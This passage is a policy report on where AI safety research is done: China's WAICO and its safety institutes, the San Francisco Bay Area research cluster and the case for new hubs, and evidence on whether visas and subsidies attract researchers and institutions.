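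In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published more direct safety work, a framework for identifying and managing the risks of frontier systems, and then used it to test Chinese and foreign models. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* called this a significant step, but judged that China's work on testing and safeguards was still far less developed than American and British work. The laboratory has since expanded a programme called AI45, which studies the safety of robots and of AI used in science, and tries to work out what happens inside models. At the 2026 conference, Zhou presented a plan to test a model's abilities, safety and use of tools together throughout its development.

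Concordia AI also monitors frontier models and launched a second version of this monitoring at the 2026 conference. Its *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported in May that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk scores had risen severalfold, with several models crossing a key threshold. The publication of these results suggests that safety organisations in China have some room to report bad news about AI models.

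Shanghai AI Laboratory is poorly suited to be a national testing institute. It depends on the government, and because it builds models and does some commercial work, it might have to judge its own competitors. Triolo found little public evidence that it can demand unreleased models from companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its findings affect whether regulators approve a model. Britain's institute has no legal right to unreleased models, but it doesn't build rival models, so a developer has less to lose by giving it access.

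### Shanghai and Beijing

China's national regulators and much of its AI governance research are in Beijing. Tsinghua University's institute for international AI governance works on testing standards and cross-border cooperation. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led by Zeng Yi, studies catastrophic risks and autonomous AI agents. In February 2025 China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as the country's self-declared counterpart to the AI safety institutes. It is a network of organisations rather than one body with its own testers.

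In Triolo's view, Shanghai builds the tools for testing models and Beijing decides which risks to test for. This is broadly right, but their work overlaps. Zeng's group in Beijing has a test suite, ForesightSafety Bench, and Shanghai AI Laboratory helped to write a framework for managing risk. Researchers from both cities also appear at the same workshops. A specialist who wants to study the internals of a large model would probably choose Shanghai, while one who wants to influence Chinese regulation has more reason to be in Beijing.

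The national government seems to be dividing international bodies between Beijing and Shanghai. Beijing has the World Data Organization, and SESEC describes a plan in which the capital leads on data and Shanghai on AI. Shanghai therefore owes its new headquarters largely to decisions by the national government. The premier proposed WAICO, the foreign minister signed the agreement and Xi introduced the organisation to the world. To copy Shanghai's success, a city such as Incheon or Vienna would first need a national government willing to found an organisation.

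### A parallel order?

The Decoder's *China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization is President Xi's clearest play* described WAICO as a bid to build a parallel system of AI governance outside Western influence, and noted that no Western country had signed. The European signatories are Belarus, Serbia and Georgia.

Michael Caster, who works on China for the free-speech group ARTICLE 19, says WAICO can have an effect without replacing the UN. It can bring governments together, set technical standards and train officials, who can then promote what they have learned in more powerful bodies. He fears that China will use these channels to make state control of information seem normal. A regulator might return from a Chinese training course convinced that the government should decide which political questions a chatbot can answer, and argue for that at the UN. Caster also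 thinks that China's leadership of AI governance is still more an ambition than a fact.

Chinese officials reply that WAICO is a "useful supplement" to the UN, which they call the main channel for AI governance, and that members can develop AI in their own way (Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025)). WAICO's plans for training and access to computing partly support this reply, because they closely match those of a fund that Guterres has proposed for the UN, and the two could work together. But WAICO is not part of the UN, and its members could agree on standards before the UN produced anything binding.

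Graylin thinks the critics are right about China's intentions and the defenders are right about what WAICO offers. He recommends that Western governments take part as observers and help write testing standards. That seems better than a boycott, which would leave developing countries with only one source of help and no outside scrutiny of it.

Other specialists doubt that WAICO will do much. Blablová thinks it mostly puts a formal structure around projects that China already runs with individual countries. She suggests that Chinese rules and standards may spread more through the models and equipment WAICO's members adopt than through its documents. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China notes that China's earlier attempts to found technology-governance bodies have not been especially successful. She finds this offer more attractive than most, but wants to see a broader range of countries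 sign before she believes it is gaining support. Eight more countries signed later, none of them a major Western economy.

### What China means by safety

The charge that China puts development ahead of safety depends partly on what "safety" means. The Chinese term *anquan* covers both safety and security, and officials have often used it to mean social stability. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators said that in practice it still meant security and control of information. He found that developers generally treated safety as a set of rules to obey and that most paid little attention to the risk of losing control of AI. Several developers blamed American chip restrictions, arguing that a company short of computing power will cut back on testing. That trade-off is real, although the developers have an interest in blaming the restrictions.

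Triolo attended the same conference and came away more hopeful. Xi's speech impressed him, and a leading safety researcher joked to him that Xi's remarks on the subject "could have been written by me". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, said the speech was the first time Xi is known to have mentioned loss of control as a risk specific to AI, but she was not sure he meant the same thing by it as safety researchers do. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, thinks Chinese leaders have become more interested as their country's models approach the frontier.

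The record of Chinese companies gives some reason for caution. Several signed commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit to manage severe risks, but by AI Frontiers' count in 2025 none had fulfilled them, and companies elsewhere had complied unevenly too. China's regulator and developers have done more since Xi's speech. In September 2026 Concordia AI reported that the country's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks. It also reported a staged release of GLM-5.3, a leading Chinese open-weight model. This supports Triolo's view, although the pressure on developers came from a national regulator and not from WAICO.

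WAICO could still help make the models its members use safer. Blablová cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to trick into unsafe answers than comparable Western ones, and those models are spreading because they are cheap and anyone can adapt them. Shanghai AI Laboratory has the skills to test them in members' languages, and WAICO's Council could request such tests, ideally starting with its first work programme.

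## The San Francisco Bay Area, and whether researchers should concentrate or spread out

One argument for working in the San Francisco Bay Area is that people who want to make advanced AI safe should be near the people who build it. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their main offices in San Francisco. A researcher in nearby Berkeley who wants to know why one of Anthropic's models behaves oddly may have a friend on the team that trained it, while a researcher in London may have to rely on what the company has published. Another reason to go is that more safety researchers do technical work in the Bay Area than anywhere else, though the field has argued for years about whether it gains from having so many in one place.

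### A cluster that nobody planned

No city government set out to make the Bay Area a centre of AI safety research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to study how advanced AI might go wrong, was founded in 2000 and later settled in Berkeley. A community of "rationalists", many of whom had met through blogs about how to reason better, grew up around it. *Location Discussion Takeaways* (2020), an online post by a MIRI employee, estimated that at least 400 of them lived in the Bay Area before the pandemic. The employee counted about 38 shared houses, assumed five people in each, and roughly doubled the total because about half the community seemed to live in such houses. Many of these people did not work on AI, but they gave newcomers somewhere to live and people to talk to.

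The universities and the developers came next. The University of California, Berkeley, started its Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016, around the time OpenAI began, and Stanford started a safety centre in 2018. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists three Berkeley non-profits, Redwood Research, the Alignment Research Center and Constellation, as dating from the same year.

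They could all recruit from an industry that was already there. Brookings' *New data shows that without intervention generative AI jobs will continue to cluster* found that the Bay Area had nearly a quarter of American job postings for generative AI in the year to July 2023. A commenter on *The rationalist community's location problem* (2020) pointed out that MIRI could persuade a top programmer to move to the Bay Area more easily than to Montevideo, Blackpool or even Phoenix.

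Constellation made this loose collection of people more like an institution. It runs a shared research centre in Berkeley where safety organisations have desks and new ones can get office space and operational support. Weekly attendance was over 100 people in 2025, according to Constellation's job advert *Operations Assistant*, and over 200 by 2026, according to its *Events Coordinator*. Both figures include people employed elsewhere, at universities, companies and governments, so they measure attendance rather than jobs created.

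Constellation also trains people. Its Astra programme brings fellows to Berkeley for five months, with $8,400 a month to live on and about $15,000 a month for research costs, according to *Astra Fellowship*. That comes to roughly $117,000 a fellow, excluding staff and building costs. Constellation also supports the fellowships that Anthropic and OpenAI offer to outside researchers, so a newcomer may get to know people at a developer before applying for a job there.

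### How many researchers are there?

There is no good census by city. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people worldwide worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, and another 500 on governance, policy and advocacy, but it counts them by organisation. Ten organisations based mainly in the Bay Area account for 208 of the technical staff, about a third. These are Anthropic, OpenAI, the Berkeley and Stanford centres, Redwood Research, Constellation, FAR.AI, the mentoring programme MATS, METR (which tests models for dangerous abilities) and Goodfire (which studies their inner workings). The total includes some staff who work in other cities and leaves out several smaller Bay Area groups.

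The true numbers are probably higher. The estimates are based on team pages, LinkedIn and intuitive guesses from what each organisation produces, and they exclude anyone who works on safety only some of the time. They put technical safety staff at 40 for Anthropic and 15 for OpenAI. They list 50 technical staff at the British testing institute, which reports more than 100, though recent hiring may explain some of that gap. If the estimates miss more people at large developers than at small non-profits, the Bay Area's real share could be well above a third.

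### Why people stay

People may stay in a hub because it is the best place for their work, or because they would lose their friends and most of their possible employers if they left by themselves. Berkeley's rationalists had heard for years that they should live somewhere cheaper and friendlier, but nobody agreed on where. The suggestions in *The rationalist community's location problem* included Prague and a castle.

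The pandemic gave them an unusually good chance to leave. Work had gone online, many of the shared houses had broken up, and MIRI was considering a move to the Toronto area or rural New Hampshire. The MIRI employee and some housemates went through all the rationalists they knew and could think of only five who might follow MIRI to New Hampshire, and in the end MIRI stayed in Berkeley.

The employee recommended staying in the Bay Area because everybody was already there, but probably disliked it more than most of its rationalists did and would have moved everyone to Oxford if a magic wand could do it. A commenter proposed copying the Free State Project, in which libertarians promised to move to New Hampshire once 20,000 of them had signed up. Nobody has to move first under such a contract, and the commenter thought 50 signatures might be enough for the rationalists.

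People who want to leave the Bay Area usually cite high rents. Commenters in 2020 put Seattle's rents at 40% below San Francisco's and 20% below Berkeley's, and one said that housing in Phoenix cost a fifth as much as in Berkeley. But another had lived in North Oakland for six years and, mostly by sharing housing, had kept rent to $1,000 a month or less in all but one of them. A 25-year-old fellow can share for a while, but it is much harder for someone with two children, so the cost of living in the Bay Area affects which people the field can attract as well as how much it has to pay them.

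### Changing jobs without moving house

Supporters of concentration stress how easily people can change employers. The MIRI employee and Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, had each worked at four organisations in the rationalist and effective altruist communities. They could do so because enough employers were nearby. In June 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, hired its president, Devin Kim, from the AI developer xAI, where he had led work on the tools for training its Grok models (CAIS (2026)).

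A local job market also makes it safer to leave an employer. Adam Scholl, quoted in *Location Discussion Takeaways*, called this having "lines of retreat". A programmer who falls out with a safety non-profit in Berkeley can take a well-paid technology job without losing her friends. If MIRI had moved to rural New Hampshire, it would have been the only employer of its kind there, and an employee who thought it was making a serious mistake would have had a strong reason to keep quiet.

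But concentration only helps people who can live in the Bay Area. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* argues that the field is losing mid-career professionals, who can't move as easily as recent graduates. Seattle, Denver, Atlanta and Montreal have many engineers but no shared office for AI safety. An engineer in Denver with a mortgage and a partner's career to consider may turn down a job in Berkeley even if convinced that the work matters. Similarly, someone with a good idea for a new organisation may never start it because nobody nearby can criticise the plan or help with the paperwork. Immigration rules exclude others, which was part of the case for LISA in London.

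People change employers across long distances. A co-leader of Constellation's research programmes came from Britain's AI Security Institute, and other Constellation staff used to run MATS's London programme and a safety centre in Cambridge, England. Jade Leung went the other way, leading OpenAI's governance team before she joined the AI Security Institute. If most of the movement is towards Berkeley, however, smaller hubs may lose the people they train. The MIRI employee thought that local groups elsewhere might be stronger without the "Berkeley brain drain".

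### Lunch

The best-known story about a chance meeting in this community is about LessWrong, the forum where much of the argument about location took place. Habryka had moved to the Bay Area because MIRI and a related training organisation were there. He said he would probably not have started the forum's second version without a social connection to another rationalist, who wrote as Vaniver. The MIRI employee suspected there were more such stories but felt confident telling only one.

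Constellation tries to make such meetings happen more often. It employs an executive chef, partly so that people will eat together. Jaime Sevilla, who directs the research group Epoch AI, says that "every lunch sparks rich discussions about AI's future", but Constellation publishes this praise on its own website, and there is no published record of the lunches that led to nothing. Some of the projects that began over lunch might also have begun by email. Studies of proximity in other sciences offer a better test of how often projects would have begun anyway.

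The same closeness could also make people think alike. The MIRI employee had tried several times to map the friendships and working relationships in the Bay Area community, and always got a single connected web. A young researcher who says the community's favourite research method is a dead end may be contradicting her housemate, her supervisor and the reviewer of her next grant application. She might also be less likely to reach that conclusion if everyone she eats with assumes the opposite. A commenter in the 2020 debate warned that living in a social bubble can get in the way of finding the truth.

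A smaller hub would not necessarily be better, since thirty people in one office in Denver could easily agree with one another more than the hundreds in Berkeley do. A new hub adds variety only if its members disagree with those of other hubs, as the British and Bay Area communities are said to disagree with each other. If all its founders trained in Berkeley and depend on the same donors, they may simply repeat Berkeley's opinions in a cheaper city. Supporters of new hubs should therefore care about who starts them, even though finding suitable founders is harder than renting an office.

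### Living near the developers

The British government thought it worth paying for an office near the developers. In May 2024, its AI Safety Institute announced that it would open a San Francisco office that summer, with a research director and a first team of technical staff. The institute was then small, with just over 30 technical staff in London, according to Verdict (2024). The government wanted the new office to engage with the largest AI laboratories, and *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco office* (Landi, 2024) reported that it was seeking closer ties with Silicon Valley's technology companies.

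The institute gave slightly different reasons. The AI Security Institute's *Announcing our San Francisco office* mentions hiring first, then work with its American counterpart and contact with other researchers. The institute's *Our fourth progress report* describes wanting to work "hand in glove" with the United States. So the office is evidence that officials valued the Bay Area's job market and researchers as well as its developers. The American testing centre, CAISSI, has offices in Washington and downtown San Francisco. But it employs only US citizens, and none of the teams on its careers page was hiring at the end of September 2026.

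Being close to AI companies has not guaranteed Britain access to their models, which may also depend on the US government. In September 2026 the British institute said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. Reports that month claimed the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, wrote that its way of working, which depends on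 seeing models before release, had been under threat.

Being nearby probably does more for individuals. In August 2026 organisers planned to bring 40 leading debaters, half of them national champions, to Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley, to interest them in AI safety. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* says that speakers would come from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Engineers are easier to recruit for such talks when they live nearby, but they still can't show the audience an unreleased model. Local researchers may learn which questions a developer cares about and whom to ask for a job, but a formal test requires an agreement with the developer wherever the tester lives.

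The other difficulty with this premise is that a researcher who moves to Berkeley gets closer to OpenAI but is far from every national government, including her own if she is British or Singaporean. The testers whose warning about AI Andy Burnham quoted to Parliament worked for his own government in London. The government's AI Security Institute uses this closeness to recruit, telling applicants about its direct lines to Downing Street in *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, a July 2026 advert for a London post.

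Bay Area organisations seem to agree that they need people elsewhere. The Center for AI Safety's *Member of Program Staff* listed setting up a hub in Washington among possible projects for a new employee. In 2026 the Center also created a Frontier Security Institute, led by a former adviser to the US defence secretary, to explain frontier AI to national security officials. Constellation invites senior decision-makers to Berkeley for briefings, but once they return home they still have to find someone who can answer further questions.

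### When would a new hub help?

*There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* accepts that a new hub might do more harm than good if it keeps people away from places where they would have achieved more. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new hub has 30 people. Eighteen would never have moved to the Bay Area, and each gains 0.3 researcher-years annually from having colleagues nearby, where a researcher-year is the work a typical full-time researcher does in a year. The other 12 would have moved there, and each loses 0.2 researcher-years annually by staying away. The net gain is (18 × 0.3) − (12 × 0.2) = 3.0 researcher-years annually, before running costs.

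The answer depends most on how many people would have moved anyway. If *n* of the 30 would not have moved, then

net gain = 0.3*n* − 0.2(30 − *n*) = 0.5*n* − 6

which is zero when *n* is 12. With the two groups swapped, so that 12 would have stayed put and 18 would have gone to California, the hub achieves nothing. With only 10 who would have stayed put, it costs the field one researcher-year annually, even though all 30 members might be happy with their new office and recommend it to their friends.

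With the original 18 and 12, the net gain also disappears if each of the 12 loses 0.45 of a researcher-year instead of 0.2. A loss that large could be realistic for someone whose work depends on daily contact with a developer's engineers. The calculation also leaves out the help those 12 would have given colleagues in the Bay Area. If each of them would have added 0.25 of a researcher-year to their colleagues' work, that alone would cancel the gain of 3.0.

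The work of running a hub could also cancel out its benefit. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* warns that the people who can set up a hub well have other valuable things to do. If three people who would otherwise have been typical researchers spend the year finding a building and organising events, they use up the entire net gain. Money is probably less of a problem, since the essay describes the field as generally not short of it.

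Longer visits would strengthen the case for new hubs. Constellation offers established researchers funded stays of three to six months, after which they can go home knowing whom to call. If visits like these halved the loss for the 12 potential movers, the net gain would rise from 3.0 to 4.2 researcher-years. The MIRI employee also passed on a suggestion that Bay Area staff spend a couple of months living near local groups elsewhere, and wanted the community to pay more attention to secondary hubs such as Prague, where EU citizens can live much more easily than in the United States.

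The example supports starting hubs in cities with many experienced engineers who are tied to the place, and being more careful in university towns, where graduates are about to move anyway. Starting a hub is hard because an empty office attracts nobody, and a city without an office may never gather enough people to fill one. One reader who replied to *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* thought a new hub in Boston was long overdue, and that one in Seattle would make sense once there was more momentum. Before signing a lease in Seattle, an organiser could ask local engineers which safety jobs they have turned down because they would have had to move, since even a few refused offers would be better evidence of demand than many people saying they like the idea.

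## Whether public inducements bring researchers and institutions

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government spends £20 million on attracting AI safety researchers and 100 of them arrive. The minister will say that each one cost £200,000. But some would have come anyway, because they already had a job offer or were following a partner. If only 25 came because of the money, each of those 25 cost £800,000. In general,

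cost per additional researcher = spending ÷ (arrivals × share who came because of the money)

The share in that formula is the additionality, which can't be calculated from a count of arrivals alone. Estimating it usually requires comparing recipients with similar people or places that received no money.

Displacement can make the result worse nationally. If a city had made the offer, and 15 of the 25 researchers had left jobs elsewhere in the same country, the city would have gained 25 researchers but the country only ten, at £2 million each.

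Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how well public inducements attract AI safety researchers and institutions. Evidence exists for other sciences, companies and international organisations, but its quality is uneven and much of it concerns a slightly different question.

### Researchers

China's Young Thousand Talents programme, which began in 2010, tries to bring home scientists under 40 who work abroad. Times Higher Education's *China’s Young Thousand Talents fails to attract ‘top’ scientists* lists a tax-free payment of 500,000 yuan (£60,600) and a start-up grant of 1 million to 3 million yuan. Recruits must work in China full-time. The wider Thousand Talents Plan often let its recruits keep their American posts, according to Axios' *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says* (2023).

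Shi, Liu and Wang (2023), in *Has China's Young Thousand Talents program been successful in recruiting and nurturing top-caliber scientists?*, studied 339 people from the program's first four cohorts who accepted an offer and 73 who turned one down. As a group, the recruits would have ranked at about the top 15% of early-career scientists active in research in the United States. But the very best candidates, roughly the top tenth, were less likely to accept. Most of those who came were postdocs or research fellows, who usually work in someone else's laboratory, according to HKU Business School (2023), where Wang teaches. South China Morning Post's *China’s return incentive scheme lures young scientists* reported that leading researchers who stayed in the West preferred its lighter "administrative intervention".

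The researchers then compared the recruits' later output with that of scientists who had stayed overseas. They matched each recruit with peers who had earned a doctorate at the same institution, in the same field and at about the same time, and who had a similar early record of publications and citations. Physics World's *Participants of China’s Young Thousand Talents programme see productivity boost* describes the comparison group as overseas scientists with Chinese surnames, so the team may have chosen its matches from that group. The recruits were 27% more productive than their peers. They published fewer papers as first author and many more as last author, the position that usually goes to the head of the laboratory. HKU Business School attributes the gain mainly to more funding and larger teams, especially in biology and chemistry.

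Part of that 27% may reflect the change of job. The head of a laboratory puts her name on its papers, so her count rises when she gets a team, even if the team members would have written as much for someone else. Matching on early records also can't account for ambition, and the people who went home to run a group may have been more ambitious. Because the comparison starts after the move, it can't show how many of the 339 would have gone back without the grant, perhaps to be near their parents.

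The young scientists who accepted moved for the chance to run their own group, which many could not get abroad, while the top scientists who refused already had one. In technical AI safety, the equivalent offer would probably be a small team and a large allowance of computing time. Governance researchers need much less equipment, so such an offer should tempt them less. Offers like this could also increase the world's total research, because they move people who lack the means to work independently to a place that provides them.

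The programme would be difficult to copy, though. It was open to any nationality, but few people who weren't Chinese used it. Britain could try something similar with the British researchers in Berkeley, but Singapore has far fewer citizens abroad to bring back.

### Visas

A visa costs the government very little, so it matters less than with a grant if most recipients would have come anyway. Even if only one visa holder in twenty came because of the visa, the government would have wasted little money on the other nineteen.

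Britain's Global Talent visa lets established or promising researchers stay for up to five years at a time without a job offer, and they can change employers freely. This suits AI safety, where a researcher may go from a fellowship to a start-up to a testing institute in two years. Singapore's Overseas Networks & Expertise Pass also lasts five years and allows several employers at once, but the usual route requires a salary of at least S$30,000 a month. A manager at a frontier developer might earn that, but a researcher at a small non-profit almost certainly doesn't and would have to qualify through outstanding achievements. China introduced its K visa in October 2025 for young science and technology graduates, who can apply without an employer or host. When it launched, it was unclear whether holders could take ordinary jobs.

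In the United States, by contrast, President Trump ordered employers in September 2025 to pay $100,000 for each new petition for an H-1B, the main visa for skilled foreign workers, if the worker was outside the country. The order was to run for a year unless he extended it. The government then changed the lottery for these visas to favour better-paid jobs, starting in early 2026.

Anthropic or OpenAI can afford the $100,000 H-1B payment for an engineer it badly wants, but the payment is nearly as much as Constellation, a Berkeley non-profit, spends on a fellow for five months. Universities and many non-profit research organisations are exempt from the H-1B lottery, but they generally had to make the payment too. Foreign students already in the United States could mostly avoid it by changing status there, and people with a strong enough record could apply for a different visa. The order therefore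 most affected junior researchers still living abroad, whom London and Singapore also have the best chance of recruiting.

This is close to a natural experiment. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, could compare foreign applications for its technical posts before and after September 2025, using British applications to account for growing interest in AI generally. A jump among foreign applicants alone would suggest that American policy was the cause. It would be little evidence that Britain's own visa attracts researchers, because that visa didn't change that month.

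### Companies

For decades, American states and counties have paid companies to move. *Evaluating State and Local Business Incentives* (Slattery and Zidar, 2020) examined 543 large deals made between 2002 and 2017. The average subsidy was $178 million for about 1,500 promised jobs, or $120,000 a job. Companies doing scientific research and development, the closest match to an AI laboratory, received about $219,000 a job.

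In one of these deals, Tennessee gave Volkswagen a package worth $558 million in 2008 for a 2,000-job car plant in Chattanooga. The runner-up was Huntsville, Alabama, less than two hours' drive away, which had offered at least $386 million. Because Volkswagen nearly chose Huntsville, the economists use what happened there as a reasonable guide to what would have happened in Chattanooga without the plant. Chattanooga's county gained about 2,750 jobs in making vehicles and other transport equipment. Officials had forecast 14,000 jobs in total, but Slattery and Zidar found no evidence of the rest.

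Slattery and Zidar found that counties that won competitions for subsidized companies ended up with about 1,100 more jobs in the company's industry than the runners-up, but they found no strong evidence of growth outside that industry. Earlier studies using the same method had found wider benefits. Slattery and Zidar think the results differ because those studies selected large investments, while their sample consists of large subsidies, which don't always bring large investments.

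These comparisons measure what a place gains by winning, but they don't show whether it won because of the subsidy. Tennessee seems to have offered Volkswagen more than Alabama did, but wages in the industry were also much lower in Chattanooga, at about $50,000 against $87,000. Bartik (2018), in *'But For' Percentages*, reviewed 34 estimates of how often incentives change a company's decision and concluded that they typically change the decisions of between 2% and 25% of the companies that get them. The rest would have made a similar choice anyway. The 25 researchers in 100 in the opening example would therefore be a good result by the standards of company subsidies. At 2%, each additional researcher would cost £10 million.

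Bartik also thinks many of the studies overestimate the effect. Others are less pessimistic about the biggest projects, and Slattery's earlier work found that deals influence where the largest establishments go. But a British grant scheme had most of its effect on the smallest firms, because large ones could take the money without changing their plans.

Governments have an electoral reason to keep paying incentives even when the incentives attract little that would not have come anyway. US states raised their incentive spending by more than 20% in half of the election years when the governor was running again, compared with about a fifth of other cases. Voters can see a new factory, but they are unlikely to ask whether it would have come without the incentive.

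### The case against building clusters

An official might answer that the subsidy is for the whole cluster and that one company is only the start. Gilles Duranton, whose work with Puga explains why clusters form, is sceptical of this. Duranton (2011), in *California Dreamin’*, calls the case for cluster policy "theoretically ambiguous and empirically very weak". (The institution that paid for the study disagreed so strongly that it asked him not to name it.)

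He accepts that clusters make people more productive, but the effect is small. Doubling a place's specialisation in an industry goes with a rise of about 4% in productivity there, and in a French study, accounting for better workers choosing to live in clusters roughly halved the estimated effect on wages. In the agglomeration formula Y = L^(1+ε), these findings would put ε at around 0.04 or lower, well below the 0.1 used to illustrate the formula. A government would have to change its local economy enormously for a modest gain in productivity.

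Duranton's other objection is that local officials can't easily choose what their city specialises in. From 1999, France tried to do this by subsidising firms in selected industries and areas. The productivity of those firms fell by about 5% relative to others. He doubts that so limited a scheme could have done that much harm and suspects that the firms that got into it were already struggling, because weak companies have the most time to lobby. He would rather have local governments work on transport, housing and schools, which they know how to improve.

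Later work counts against Duranton's finding of little evidence that clusters help innovation. In *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, Moretti (2021) followed 109,846 inventors and found that those who moved to a city with many others in their field went on to produce noticeably more patents, and better ones. An earlier version of the paper estimated that spreading inventors evenly across American cities would cut the country's patents by about 11%. AI safety researchers also have more in common with Moretti's inventors than with typical French employees. But Moretti studied clusters that already existed, and his result doesn't show that a government could have created them.

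The second reply is that governments mostly don't try to. Ketels (2013), in *Recent research on competitiveness and clusters*, points out that most cluster programmes work with industries a region already has, for example by getting firms to cooperate. He finds the evidence on them fragmentary and moderately positive. Danish and Swedish firms in such projects did better than similar firms outside, though the French scheme is a counterexample. Ketels is not neutral, because he builds on the work of Michael Porter, the main target of Duranton's paper, but his distinction between supporting existing industries and starting new ones is still useful. A desk at LISA helps people who are already in London or want to be there, whereas a safety centre in a city without any safety researchers is the sort of project Duranton attacks.

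Duranton does not want to ban competition between places, because the city that would benefit most from a newcomer should be willing to bid the most, and competition will steer the newcomer there. This assumes that bids reflect benefits. Slattery and Zidar found that counties with average wages below $40,000 paid over $350,000 a job, while those with wages above $100,000 paid less than $100,000. Poor counties may gain more from each job, or they may have to pay more because companies don't want to go there. A city far from any safety researchers should expect to pay a similar premium.

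### What would show that Britain won over Anthropic?

British officials and London's mayor courted Anthropic, which had about 200 staff in the city. Within weeks, the company was leasing space there for 800. No subsidy is on record. Anthropic would probably have expanded in London anyway, but the courtship might have made the expansion larger or earlier.

The most useful evidence would be Anthropic's instructions to its property agents. If the agents were already looking for 800 desks in January 2026, before the officials called, the officials didn't affect the size of the office. If the agents were looking for 400 until March, the officials might have. A shortlist would also help, because a rival that narrowly lost, such as Dublin or Zurich, could serve as a comparison city, as Huntsville did. So would evidence that officials removed an obstacle, perhaps over visas for transferred staff,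 and that Anthropic had made its removal a condition of expanding.

A second stock-market listing in London, which was among the British proposals, would be better evidence that inducements work than the office is. A company with many British customers needs British staff whatever the government says, but it has much less need to list its shares there.

Most of the evidence so far suggests that Anthropic's London expansion is part of its commercial growth. The company was also expanding in New York and Asia, so rapid growth in London needs no special explanation. OpenAI, which had not fallen out with the Pentagon, announced its London office in the same week. The comparison is imperfect because Britain was courting OpenAI too, but two rivals that expand in the same district at the same time are probably responding to the same customers and engineers.

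The dispute with the Pentagon could have influenced the company more than London's courtship did. Managers had just seen their own government declare the company a supply chain risk, which could have made them want more of their staff abroad even without a letter from Sadiq Khan.

If courtship were as likely to be decisive as the subsidies Bartik studied, it would account on average for between 12 and 150 of the 600 extra places. The lower end seems more likely, since the companies he studied were given money. Even 12 would be a lot to gain from some proposals and a letter, as long as Britain didn't also keep its AI rules weak in exchange.

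### International organisations

Geneva now faces competition for the international organisations it hosts. After the Trump administration froze most foreign aid and left the World Health Organization, UN agencies started looking for cheaper places to put their staff. Swiss officials say about 20 countries are trying to attract these agencies, according to Swissinfo's *Rival cities vie to ‘poach’ international organisations from Geneva* (September 2026). The officials named Austria, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

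Most of these countries want one part of Geneva's work. Spain is promoting Valencia for digitalisation and data, France is building up Lyon for health, and Vienna wants more of the UN. One Swiss official called this "blatant poaching" and said that some governments offer a sum for each person who moves from Geneva to their city. The official gave no amounts and named no governments, and Switzerland benefits if the threat sounds serious. But the practice is plausible, because an older Swissinfo report, *Relocation tempts international organisations*, described Denmark as offering moving costs, rent and a lump sum to bring UNICEF staff from Geneva to Copenhagen.

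Such payments would not prove that anyone moved because of the money. *Future of International Geneva* (Conde Gomez, 2026) cites a Reuters figure of more than 3,000 Geneva jobs that organisations have cut or are transferring to cheaper locations. The figure does not separate cuts from transfers, and an agency short of money has reason to leave Geneva even without an inducement. UNICEF is sending hundreds of posts to cities with lower costs, including Rome. The International Labour Organization is shifting some staff to Turin, where it already has a training centre. Checking whether agencies also moved to cheap cities that had offered nothing would help separate the effect of the offers from that of low rents.

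Switzerland has responded with a CHF 269 million package, which the federal government approved in June 2025 and which runs until 2029. It includes CHF 130.4 million for 2026 to 2029, according to Switzerland Global Enterprise (2025), and an interest-free loan of CHF 78 million for renovating buildings. Some of the money is for Geneva's ambitions in AI. The lower house of parliament approved the package in September 2025, but the upper house had not yet debated it when the foreign ministry published *Federal measures for International Geneva* (FDFA, 2026) in February 2026. The canton and the foundation that controls Rolex have added a separate CHF 50 million fund.

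The Swiss foreign ministry estimates that the organisations generate about CHF 4 billion of economic activity a year. That comes to CHF 20 billion from 2025 to 2029, and the federal package is about 1.3% of it. The spending would therefore look sensible if it prevented even a small number of departures, although economic activity is not the same as tax revenue and the ministry has an interest in a high estimate. Switzerland will also be paying to keep many organisations that had no intention of leaving.

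Swiss officials also argue that rivals underestimate how much an agency loses by moving, because it has to rebuild its conference facilities and its contacts with diplomats. Moving can bring other losses too, as it did for the European Medicines Agency, which assesses medicines for the EU. The agency had about 900 staff in London when Britain voted in 2016 to leave the EU, and it had to move regardless of what any city offered. Nineteen cities applied to host it.

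The governments of the other 27 members agreed on six criteria. A city had to show that

- it could have premises ready in time,
- people could reach it easily,
- there were suitable schools for the children of staff,
- partners could find work and families could get medical care, and
- the agency could keep working during the move.

The sixth criterion was a fair spread of EU agencies among countries. Ministers did not have to follow a score, and in November 2017 they voted in three rounds. Amsterdam and Milan tied in the last round, and Amsterdam won when lots were drawn.

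Amsterdam would have had no chance of hosting the agency without a bid, so all of the city's gain came from bidding. For Europe, the move added no new agency and disrupted the work of an existing one. Staff surveys before the vote suggested that about four-fifths of staff would move to Amsterdam, and fewer than a third to the least popular cities. Although Amsterdam was one of the favourites, in August 2018 the agency still expected to lose about 30% of its staff. It postponed or scaled back some of its work, including the publication of clinical data, so that it could keep assessing medicines.

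Such a loss of staff would do more harm to an AI testing institute, because few people can do its work. The UN AI centre that Austria wants for Vienna has no staff yet, so moving costs need not influence the choice of site, but the chosen city will have to persuade all of the centre's specialists to come.

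## Whether location changes what safety researchers work on

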